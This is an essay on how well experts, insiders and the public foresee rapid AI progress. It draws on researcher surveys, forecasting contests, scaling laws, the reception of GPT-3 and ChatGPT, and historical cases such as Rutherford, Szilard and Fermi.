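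In a later review, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group raised its estimate of AI progress to between 70 and 90 percent of the scenario's pace. Some of the increase may have come from a change in what it counted, because it had dropped some old predictions, including mid-2025 benchmark predictions that were much too fast. The scenario's largest error was again about public opinion, as people paid less attention to AI than it predicted.

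A pace below 100 percent does not mean that every author was surprised. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, wrote that his median date for AI that codes better than the best human programmers had been 2030, while the scenario put it in March 2027. Most of the forecasts graded so far cover the early part of the story, before AI takes over research, so they provide little evidence of whether the dramatic part will happen.

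### What surveys of researchers can show

AI Impacts has run the best-known series of surveys of AI researchers. It writes to people who have recently published at leading conferences, most of whom don't reply. It received 352 responses in 2016, from about one in five of those contacted, and 2,778 in 2023. The main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

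The last two surveys were only a year apart, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between them. Researchers evidently changed their minds, though the 2023 survey invited people from more conferences, which may explain some of the shift. The new date may be more or less accurate than the old one, but none of these forecasts can be scored until the predicted machines arrive or the date passes.

Wording affects forecasts more than ChatGPT did. Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their median answer was 2116, 69 years later than for every task. But an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions, which rules out Sarma and colleagues' suggestion that the gap arises because the occupation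 question also requires companies to deploy the machines. More likely, respondents picture a few difficult jobs when they read "occupation" and something easier when they read "task".

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked some people for the year by which a milestone would have a 50 percent chance of being reached, and others for the chance of reaching it within a given number of years. People asked the second way tend to give answers that imply later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such changes shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years, about as much as forecasts moved between 2022 and 2023. Forecasts also differed by region in 2016, when respondents from Asia expected it to take 30 years for machines to be able to do every task, and those from North America expected 74.

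A survey question can also measure something different from what readers assume. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, and reported the average answer, 23 percent, as the chance of rapid progress. A 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that these are different quantities. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of her colleagues to choose "rapid progress", should answer 25 percent even though her own probability of rapid progress is zero.

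Surveys measure changes of opinion best when the same people answer twice. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040. The scale had ten levels, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the participants changed their answer by no more than one level. These are small changes after nine months of rapid progress, though someone who already expected that progress had no reason to change their answer.

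The earliest surveys also included questions about nearer milestones, and people can now check those forecasts. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, but ChatGPT could arguably do it in 2022. One milestone is weak evidence, but a survey with many of them would help readers judge which respondents to trust about more distant dates.

### Are benchmarks forecast too slowly and deployment too quickly?

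In many of these cases, people underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated what it would do in the world.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coulom and Bostrom, 2014: a program beats the best Go players | About 2024 | 2016 | Too slow |
| Hypermind, 2021: MATH score in June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow |
| Hypermind, 2021: MMLU score in June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too slow |
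| XPT superforecasters, 2022: olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% chance | It happened | Too slow |
| AI Digest readers: revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Ford, 2016: autonomous ride service at high volume | 2021 | Not by 2021 | Too fast |
| Hinton, 2016: AI does better than radiologists | 5 to 10 years | Record radiology training posts in 2025 | Too fast |
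| AI Digest readers: SWE-Bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| AI Digest readers: Americans who call technology the top problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too fast |

The first half of the pattern holds for most of the benchmark forecasts made in 2021 and 2022, but less well since. Metaculus and Steinhardt were about right for 2023, and the AI Digest's readers were close on most benchmarks for 2025. Those readers expected rapid progress and the XPT's superforecasters did not, so the direction of the error depends heavily on who is forecasting. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Across those 69 as a whole, Open Philanthropy found no evidence that the forecasts were consistently too fast or too slow. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) also mentions a 2021 analysis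 of 64 AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

Even unbiased forecasters would make more large underestimates than large overestimates of benchmark scores, because a record can rise but never fall. When the best MATH score was 6.9 percent and forecasters predicted 12.7, their forecast could have been at most 5.8 points too high but as much as 87 points too low. Contest questions add to this imbalance because researchers tend to write them about new, difficult benchmarks, where scores are still near zero.

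Revenue doesn't fit the second half of the pattern. Sales are a direct measure of how much people use AI, and even the AI Digest's enthusiastic readers expected only about half of the actual figure. *AI 2027* also forecast slightly too little revenue, though it predicted faster progress overall than has occurred. Revenue can grow without much economic effect, since companies may pay for tools that don't make them more productive, but nobody in these contests has yet tested forecasts of productivity or employment.

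Forecasts about self-driving cars and radiologists may have failed because replacing a driver or a doctor requires many institutions to agree, while a company can start paying for a chatbot in an afternoon. That would explain why AI revenue beat the forecasts and robotaxis fell short, but the explanation was devised afterward to fit three or four cases.

The fairest way to compare forecasts of AI's test scores with forecasts of its effects on the world is to use ones that the same people made at the same time. The AI Digest's survey comes closest. On each of its five benchmarks, the median forecast was within about a quarter of the actual score. The median was too low by nearly half for revenue and too high by a factor of three for public concern. The median probability that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons was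 only 30 percent, and OpenAI did raise it. These results suggest that people forecast AI's effects on the world less accurately than its test scores, but don't consistently expect those effects too soon. Epoch AI thinks forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer. The survey had only a few questions about such effects, and its 421 respondents chose to take part.

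## Whether the people building a technology can see the jump coming

People inside a laboratory see results months before most forecasters, who rely on published work. Three famous stories suggest that insiders can still fail to notice an approaching take-off. Wilbur Wright, Ernest Rutherford and Enrico Fermi each knew a subject better than almost anyone alive, and each doubted an advance less than ten years before it happened. The stories are mostly true, but the doubts were more reasonable than the retellings imply.

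### Wilbur Wright in 1901

Wilbur Wright said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that "man would not fly for fifty years". The brothers flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. TodayInSci's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)* prints the remark without a source, along with Wright's comment that he had distrusted himself and avoided all predictions ever since. Biographers usually trace it to a speech he gave in France in 1908, when he was already famous and was making fun of himself over something he remembered saying seven years earlier. The number is also uncertain, since the brothers' biographer Fred Kelly gave it as a thousand years.

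In the summer of 1901, the Wright brothers' new glider produced much less lift than they expected from the published tables. But that September, in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a lecture to engineers in Chicago, Wright (1901) was far more hopeful. He argued that people already knew how to build good enough wings and light enough engines, and that the age of flying machines would arrive once someone had solved balance and steering. If asked when that would happen, he would probably have given a very different answer in August than in September. The brothers then tested small wings in a wind tunnel, and by the end of 1902 they had a glider they could control.

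### Rutherford's "moonshine"

On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed hopes of atomic power as "moonshine" in a speech to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Reports of the speech differ on how firmly he did so. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes him as speaking only of "the means at present at our disposal" and of present knowledge. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the account in the journal *Nature*, left out that condition. So did *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a wire report in a New Zealand newspaper, the Ashburton Guardian. The wire report also described scientists splitting the atom into "at least eighty constituents", probably a garbled reference to the eighty-odd elements Rutherford had mentioned. A biography quotes a stronger version of the speech, in which he thought commercial control of atomic energy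 was unlikely ever to come.

His technical argument was sound. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in his Cambridge laboratory, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in 100 million caused a split. At a million electron volts per proton, the experiment would use about six million times as much energy as it released. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, compares this to powering an engine with antimatter made at a particle accelerator.

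Ernest Lawrence, who built accelerators in California, disagreed and called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". He was wrong about the method, since nobody ever got useful power by aiming protons better. The method that worked used neutrons, which have no electric charge and so can reach a nucleus without being repelled. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932.

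Rutherford may have suspected this. Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. In a 1936 lecture he said that neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could produce slow ones with little energy. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and deliberately played the prospect down. Badash and colleagues are less sure, and think the conversation with Hankey could have been idle chatter. They also quote an earlier letter in which Rutherford told a friend that atomic disintegration would have happened long ago on "this ancient planet" if it were feasible, and that he slept soundly, though he could have changed his mind later. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy, the best-known failure of expert foresight, was partly an attempt to hide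 what he foresaw.

Many physicists shared Rutherford's doubts. Newspapers reported in 1934 that Albert Einstein considered attempts to release the atom's energy fruitless. In January 1936 Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal seemed. Bohr had access to nearly everything known on the subject, and the discovery that proved him wrong came three years later.

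### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, read about Rutherford's speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences*, an edited transcript of taped recollections, Szilard (1968) recalls thinking, as he crossed a street at a traffic light, that if an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each could split another atom. The number of atoms split would double at every step, and after 80 doublings the reaction would reach as many atoms as there are in about half a kilogram of uranium.

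In 1933 Szilard had not worked in nuclear physics and got his news of it from newspapers, though people often cite him as an insider who saw the jump coming. OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, describes him as a relative unknown in the field. His first proposal to Rutherford used charged particles, which had the same inefficiency Rutherford had complained about. Szilard told his friend Edward Teller that he "was thrown out of Rutherford's office".

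Szilard's idea about neutrons was right, but he looked for the chain reaction in the wrong elements. He first suspected beryllium, because a mistake in the published mass of helium made beryllium look unstable. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction, which he later assigned to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The application listed uranium and thorium as elements that could release energy by breaking up. Szilard wanted to pay someone to test all 92 elements one by one, but he could not interest other physicists in the plan.

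At the end of 1938, after experiments on indium also failed, Szilard gave up on the chain reaction he had foreseen and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. The uranium nucleus had split in two, a process physicists named fission. This was the reaction Szilard had been missing, and in January he cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

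The specialists who had the evidence also missed it. In 1934 Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and detected several new kinds of radioactivity. Over the next four years chemists in Berlin and Paris tried to identify as many as sixteen sources and attributed ten of them to new elements heavier than uranium. They had all been splitting uranium. Badash and colleagues explain that no known reaction had ever knocked anything larger than a helium nucleus out of an atom, so nobody was looking for two large pieces. When Bohr heard, he exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Seeing the results early had not helped the specialists, because they already had a plausible explanation for them.

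### Fermi's ten percent

Once physicists knew about fission, they grasped its importance within days. In California, Robert Oppenheimer at first thought he had proved that it was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on a colleague's oscilloscope, and he was soon talking about power and bombs. At Columbia University, John Dunning wrote "Here is real atomic energy!" in his notebook on 25 January 1939.

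Fermi, who had also moved to Columbia, was more cautious. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which warns about the dangers of AI, retells the story. Szilard asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to find out what Fermi thought of a chain reaction, and Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Rabi asked him to explain, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility", by which he meant ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent was not remote if it meant people might die of it.

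Fermi put the chance that splitting uranium released neutrons, and so made a chain reaction possible, at ten percent. By March, experiments in New York and Paris had detected the neutrons. This doesn't show that his estimate was foolish, though it can sound that way when retold as 90 percent confidence that a chain reaction was impossible. Things with a ten percent chance happen one time in ten, and Fermi had set up an experiment to look for the neutrons himself. The story also comes from Szilard, who turned out to be right and told it about twenty years later. By his account, the two men differed mainly over how to be cautious. Fermi wanted to play the possibility down until there was proof, while Szilard wanted to assume the worst and prepare.

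Nuclear physicists recognised within weeks of the discovery of fission that a bomb might be possible, but most of them were wrong about how long it would take. In 1939 most thought that if anyone ever built one, it would be the next generation. That August, Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that such bombs might be too heavy to carry by air. Fermi's team achieved the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, and American aircraft dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945.

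### The forecasts that nobody retells

Writers chose these stories because the advance came soon after the doubt. Early nuclear physics also produced enthusiastic forecasts that few people now repeat. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether discs of radium would light bicycle lamps. In 1922 Francis Aston, whose measurements of atomic masses showed how much energy nuclei contain, told the same British Association that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium could drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back. He was right about the physics, but more than a century later no power station runs on hydrogen fusion. In January 1933 a newspaper reported the views of the president of MIT under the headline "Science Now Ready to Harness Vast Force".

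Badash and colleagues point out that the optimists were counting on better versions of known processes, and that nobody foresaw fission. Someone who had believed every enthusiastic physicist since 1903 would have been wrong for more than thirty years and then suddenly right, for a reason none of those physicists had given. The famous stories therefore show that an expert can doubt an advance that is very close, but not how often such doubts are mistaken.

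### The scaling laws of 2020

AI researchers had a curve they could extend, which the physicists of the 1930s lacked. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's prediction error and its size, training data and computing power. The team trained language models ranging from about a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted the next token, a word or part of a word.

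They measured error as the "loss". To calculate it, one takes the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative of its natural logarithm, and averages the results. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. When a model had enough data, its loss depended on the number of parameters *N* as follows:

*L*(*N*) = (*N*c / *N*)^0.076

Here *N*c is a constant. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84. The table applies this rule to a hypothetical model that starts with a loss of 3. The last column converts each loss back into a typical probability for the correct token.

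| Parameters | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.00 | 5% |
| 1 billion | 2.52 | 8% |
| 10 billion | 2.11 | 12% |
| 100 billion | 1.77 | 17% |

Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters, which looks like a poor return. But the improvement was predictable, so before paying for a very expensive model, a company could estimate how much better it would predict text. The company could not use the formula to work out what the model would be able to do, because nothing in the formula connects a loss of 2.11 with being able to add, translate or write a program.

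The regularity was also public. In 2017, a team at the Chinese company Baidu reported similar curves for several kinds of task. OpenAI published its own results several months before it announced GPT-3, which it built using those results.

Some of the advice in the 2020 paper was wrong. Kaplan and his colleagues recommended spending most of any extra computing power on larger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the amount of training data should grow as fast as the model. Their Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the company's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. OpenAI's insiders were right that scale would help, but they did not know the best way to scale.

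### How people received GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor. Its loss fell close to the extended curve. It could perform many new tasks when given a few examples in its instructions, without further training. In OpenAI's test, it added two-digit numbers correctly every time, while a version with 13 billion parameters did so only about half the time, a difference the scaling law had not predicted.

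Opinion about GPT-3 did not divide neatly between insiders and outsiders. In July 2020 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much" and that the model still made very silly mistakes. Yann LeCun, who had long worked on neural networks, compared scaling up language models to build intelligent machines with trying to reach the moon in high-altitude aeroplanes. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who did not work at OpenAI, argued from published papers that larger models would keep gaining new abilities.

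The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 on short stories that required everyday knowledge. They published its absurd answers in *MIT Technology Review* in August 2020 and concluded that it had no idea what it was talking about. The failures were real, but testing one model can't show how quickly the next ones will improve, and later models could handle many questions of that kind.

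The best evidence that insiders can foresee a take-off is that a few of them bet on one. Kaplan and Dario Amodei co-wrote both the scaling-law paper and the GPT-3 paper, and OpenAI had paid for GPT-3 to be far larger than any model it had built before. They and several colleagues then left to found Anthropic, where they kept building larger models. They knew little about scaling that a careful reader of their papers didn't. Their advantage was believing the curve enough to spend a great deal of money on it. However, we know about them because their bet paid off. Doug Lenat was just as committed to Cyc, which fell short of its goal.

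### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI made a more formal attempt with GPT-4. According to its March 2023 technical report, its researchers predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code soon after training began. They extrapolated from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and the prediction was very accurate.

OpenAI also tried to predict a skill, how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a test called HumanEval, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. OpenAI acknowledged that other abilities were hard to predict. On one reasoning task, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

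This was real foresight, but only over a short period. OpenAI was forecasting a model it had already designed and begun to train. The method cannot be used in the same way for a model three years away, because nobody has chosen its design or training methods. Insiders could use the method to learn that the next model would be much better, perhaps several months before the public found out.

Outsiders could not check when OpenAI had made the predictions. The company also did not disclose GPT-4's size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. In 2020 anyone could follow the scaling curve by reading papers, but by 2023 the most important new data points were private.

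### What insiders were saying at the end of 2026

Executives at AI companies now say openly that they expect large advances. The Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* quotes an essay in which Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, called the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey." He wanted the industry to slow down enough to get through it safely. He opposed stopping or pausing because he thought neither was feasible or desirable while the United States was competing with China.

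Other executives who spoke to journalists or investors that autumn were more cheerful. Altman conceded there would be setbacks but said the overall trend was that huge value was being created. Elon Musk suggested that SpaceX could be earning between $500 billion and $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. The company had made less than $20 billion in 2025, so even the lower figure would be more than 25 times as much.

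These people all have better data than their readers, and they all have something to sell. Amodei's warning is harder to dismiss as advertising, because slowing down could cost Anthropic sales. He also helped write the scaling-law paper, which gives him a better record on this question than most executives. But investors can take a warning that a product is dangerous as a sign that it is powerful, and a slowdown that applied to everyone could protect the leading companies.

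Insiders can also have reasons to say too little. A company may play down its progress to avoid regulation or keep competitors from copying its methods. Someone looking for signs of atomic power in 1935 would have found Einstein's public doubts but not the details of Szilard's chain reaction, which he was trying to keep secret. When Dunning's group confirmed fission in 1939, its members agreed at first to tell nobody else because of the international implications. So insiders' silence isn't good evidence that nothing is happening.

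Even honest insiders may disagree. Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of the most advanced AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. They also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The private data evidently leave much open to interpretation, as the uranium results did in the 1930s.

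Outsiders have only indirect evidence of how much faster a whole laboratory is producing better AI. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving faster and the OpenAI figures that support Naam's objections both concern how well models perform tasks.

That speed is the most useful thing insiders could report, since AI that accelerates its own development could bring on a much faster rise. Sarma and colleagues think the laboratories are best placed to track it, and that outsiders inferring it from indirect signs will do far worse. But a laboratory that published its figures when others didn't would risk helping competitors or attracting regulators. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies agree on common measurements, with a government's help if necessary. They also propose signs that should make planners rethink, such as AI doing more than half of AI research or finishing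 software projects of several weeks without help.

### How far an alarm should move an outsider

Until such figures exist, outsiders have to decide how much to trust what insiders say. Suppose 5 percent of half-year periods come just before a take-off, and insiders warn of a take-off in 80 percent of those periods and in 20 percent of the rest.

In 1,000 periods, insiders raise the alarm before 40 of the 50 take-offs and in 190 of the 950 ordinary periods. An alarm therefore raises the chance of a take-off from 5 percent to about 17 percent (40 in 230), and silence lowers it to 1.3 percent (10 in 770).

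A better record changes the result, but it matters a great deal which part of the record improves.

| Take-offs that insiders flag | Ordinary periods that insiders flag | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 17% |
| 95% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 5% | 46% |
| 90% | 2% | 70% |

Catching nearly every take-off hardly helps if insiders keep raising false alarms, because ordinary periods are so common that even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones. Cutting that rate from 20 to 5 percent makes each alarm more than twice as believable, even if insiders catch no more take-offs than before.

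The starting estimate matters just as much. An outsider who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a take-off should move to 50 percent after the same alarm, while one who starts at 1 percent should move only to about 4 percent. So two people who trust the speaker equally can reasonably disagree about what to expect after the same warning.

When several AI companies give the same warning, their judgments may not be independent, because the companies read the same papers, hire one another's staff and compete for the same investors. If two insiders with the original record did judge independently, two alarms would raise the chance of a jump from 5 percent to 46 percent. If the second raised the alarm only because the first did, the chance would stay at 17 percent, the same as after one alarm. The true figure probably lies somewhere in between.

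A 17 percent chance can be enough to act on, as Rabi told Fermi about a smaller one. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $10 million loss if a take-off came. It is worth buying when the chance of a take-off is above 10 percent, so the alarm justifies a purchase that wasn't justified before, even though the alarm is probably false. A precaution that costs $5 million would still not be worth buying.

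Nobody knows how often AI insiders foresee a take-off or how often they raise false alarms. If take-offs occur in 5 percent of half-year periods, one comes about every ten years, so it would take around fifty years to see how insiders did on five of them. The false-alarm rate can be estimated much sooner, because the same ten years contain about nineteen half-year periods without a take-off. If a company published dated warnings and also recorded when it saw no reason for one, outsiders could roughly estimate its false-alarm rate within a decade.

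## How the public learns that a field has taken off

Most people hear about an advance in AI from a newspaper, a product or a change at work, long after the laboratory has seen the results. Few will keep count of the warnings that AI companies give.

A result begins as a measurement that a few colleagues know about. Once the laboratory publishes a paper, usually months later, anyone can read the number, but only specialists can judge it. AlexNet's error rate in 2012 was enough to win over vision researchers, but hardly anyone else could have told whether it was good.

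A demonstration is easier to follow, but it proves less because the audience doesn't know how many attempts failed. A robot that succeeds one time in 20 has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, so its makers can probably film a success in an afternoon. The film would look the same as one of a robot that succeeds every time.

Journalists choose what to report, and they need events. Steady improvement provides few, but a sponsor's announcement counts as one even when little evidence supports it. In 1958, the press reported that the Navy's perceptron was expected to recognise its surroundings within about a year, and readers had no way to tell that the report was inaccurate.

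People can judge progress for themselves by using products, but they usually can't see the method behind them. When Google put neural networks into Android phones, owners might have noticed better dictation without learning that an old approach to AI had started to work. Effects on work come last, because employers first have to reorganise what people do. These effects are also the hardest to interpret. For example, a fall in advertisements for translators could come from better software or from a recession.

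### Thirty years of the New York Times

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) measured how the New York Times covered AI. They extracted every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" from more than three million articles published between 1986 and mid-2016, which gave them over 8,000 paragraphs. Three paid workers rated how relevant each paragraph was to AI and how optimistic it was about AI, and marked any specific hopes or concerns it expressed, such as better healthcare or humans losing control of AI.

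Workers often missed a hope or concern, so Fast and Horvitz counted one whenever a single worker marked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses, about one in five of the paragraphs it counted was a mistake. Requiring two votes would have removed the mistakes but lost 41 percent of the true cases that workers had spotted. The one-vote rule therefore makes concerns look more common than they were, though it should distort trends less.

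The share of articles mentioning AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Over the thirty years covered, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Worry that AI was progressing too slowly peaked in 1988, as the expert-systems market was collapsing. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI was more than three times as large by the 2010s as in the 1980s. Complaints about slow progress became slightly more common again towards the end of the period, but many of those articles described earlier disappointments.

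The 1995 low may be exaggerated. Developers of neural networks and speech recognition often avoided the name "AI" in those years, so a search for it would miss some articles about their work.

Coverage began to rise about three years before AlexNet won the image contest, which is odd if newspapers simply report advances late. Fast and Horvitz don't know what caused the rise, but they note that it followed a revival of neural networks in language and perception, and a front-page story about a meeting on AI's long-term future that Horvitz had helped to lead. If the story mattered most, the newspaper was responding more to researchers' talk about the future than to what their machines had done. A reader who took the extra coverage as a sign of a coming take-off would have been right, but partly by luck.

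One newspaper is also a poor measure of public opinion. To check the trend, Fast and Horvitz trained a program to recognise fear of losing control of AI and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015. They found a similar trend, although Reddit's users were not typical of the population either.

The tone of coverage may have changed since. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes a study of newspaper headlines before and after the launch of ChatGPT, which found that coverage of AI increased and became more negative after the launch. Headlines are often more negative than the articles under them, so this result isn't directly comparable with a count of paragraphs.

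### What was new about ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and very little of it was new. It was a refinement of GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI had finished in early 2022, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. Weights & Biases' *ChatGPT, OpenAI's Newest AI Model, Engages In Intelligent Dialogue* pointed out the same day that ChatGPT was based on InstructGPT, which had come out that January and followed instructions better than the basic GPT-3.

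OpenAI had trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT* stated that the company had used the same methods for ChatGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. The visible change was the conversational format, in which users could ask follow-up questions and the model could admit a mistake or reject a request.

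The public could already have tried the earlier models. OpenAI removed the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021, and anyone in a supported country could then open an account and type into a web page. But OpenAI had designed the service for software developers and charged by the amount of text. The original GPT-3 also worked best when the user wrote the beginning of a document for it to continue, an unusual way to ask a question.

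Reporters who followed language models did not treat ChatGPT's release as a turning point. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* called it an "early demo" and used part of the headline for rumors about the next model. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) reported that, by some estimates, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in January, two months after its launch.

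The reaction to ChatGPT surprised OpenAI too. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), OpenAI researcher Jan Leike said "we've been trying to catch up." John Schulman, another researcher, had expected people to find the program intuitive, and recalled a "crazy period" when his Twitter feed filled with screenshots of it. They had known for months roughly what the model could do, so evidently developers can't tell from a system's abilities when other people will care about it.

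### Why trying it changed minds

ChatGPT users chose their own questions, so they didn't have to trust OpenAI's examples. A teacher could ask for an essay on the novel her class was reading and mark it as she would a pupil's. The test was free, took a minute and required no benchmark.

ChatGPT's users could also see that other people had seen what it could do. Someone who read the GPT-3 paper in 2020 had no reason to think his neighbours had heard of it, and would have had to explain why he took it seriously. By January 2023 he could assume they had heard of ChatGPT, and could bring up the subject without sounding eccentric.

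A conversation with a chatbot shows how good it is that day, but not how fast it is improving. Someone who first used a language model in December 2022 saw two and a half years of progress since GPT-3 all at once, and had no earlier experience to compare it with. Screenshots of chatbot answers are also a biased sample, because people share the most brilliant and the silliest ones.

### The smoke-filled room

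People who see evidence of something alarming don't always react to it. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Latane and Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a room and then let smoke in through a vent.

| Who was in the room | What happened |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% reported the smoke |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% reported it |
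| Three students, none of them actors | Someone reported it in 3 of 8 groups |

If students in groups of three had each been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it in 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³), so probably in all eight. The actual result fits a chance of only about one in seven for each student.

One explanation is that each student suspects a fire but is embarrassed to look frightened, and mistakes the others' pretended calm for real calm. Latane and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation, that seeing calm people convinces a student there is no danger. Students who stayed said they had thought it probably wasn't smoke. That fits the second explanation, but an embarrassed person might say the same.

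The effect seems to depend on doubt about the danger. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, which found that the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies and can even reverse. *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* makes a milder claim, citing a meta-analysis in which the presence of others made less difference when people perceived the situation as dangerous. The smoke experiment is a reasonable comparison for AI on this point, because informed people disagree about whether AI is dangerous. It is a worse comparison in other ways. For example, the students had minutes to react, while worried members of the public have years to argue with calm ones.

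### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the experiment to argue that there would be no fire alarm for AGI. He observed that smoke from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. Yet people who sit still in smoke will leave when an alarm sounds. He thought this was because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody looks foolish for going outside.

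Eliezer Yudkowsky expected every sign of approaching AGI to be ambiguous, more like smoke than a fire alarm. People can explain away each impressive result, sometimes correctly. Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, for example, mostly showed that a machine could play superb chess without much general intelligence. Researchers also judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels, and work on the most advanced systems always feels hard. By his account, Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi doubted their own inventions a few years before they built them, so people further from the work had even less chance of seeing AGI coming. He concluded that anyone waiting for a sign that everybody accepts would wait until it was too late to do much.

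Yudkowsky also described a conference panel at which well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences in which a program must use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then right 50 to 60 percent of the time, and the panellist was confident they would not reach 80 or 90 percent.

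The silence suggests that the panel had not based its confidence on a detailed picture of the next few years. But the forecast about Winograd schemas did come true, though only barely, since programs did not pass 80 percent until 2019. So at least one of these researchers could make a specific, correct prediction about the near future when asked.

### Grace's reply

Grace (2021) doubted that fire alarms work this way even for fires. She pointed to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. All ten people who died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store were in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

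She thought that alarms mainly help people who haven't noticed a fire, such as people who are asleep. An alarm also gives a nervous person an impersonal reason to get up and look around. In schools and dormitories it works through authority, because everyone must follow a rule to go outside that someone wrote long before, when being cautious didn't look like panic. On this view, an institution could build a fire alarm for AI by deciding in advance what it will do when a system passes a certain test.

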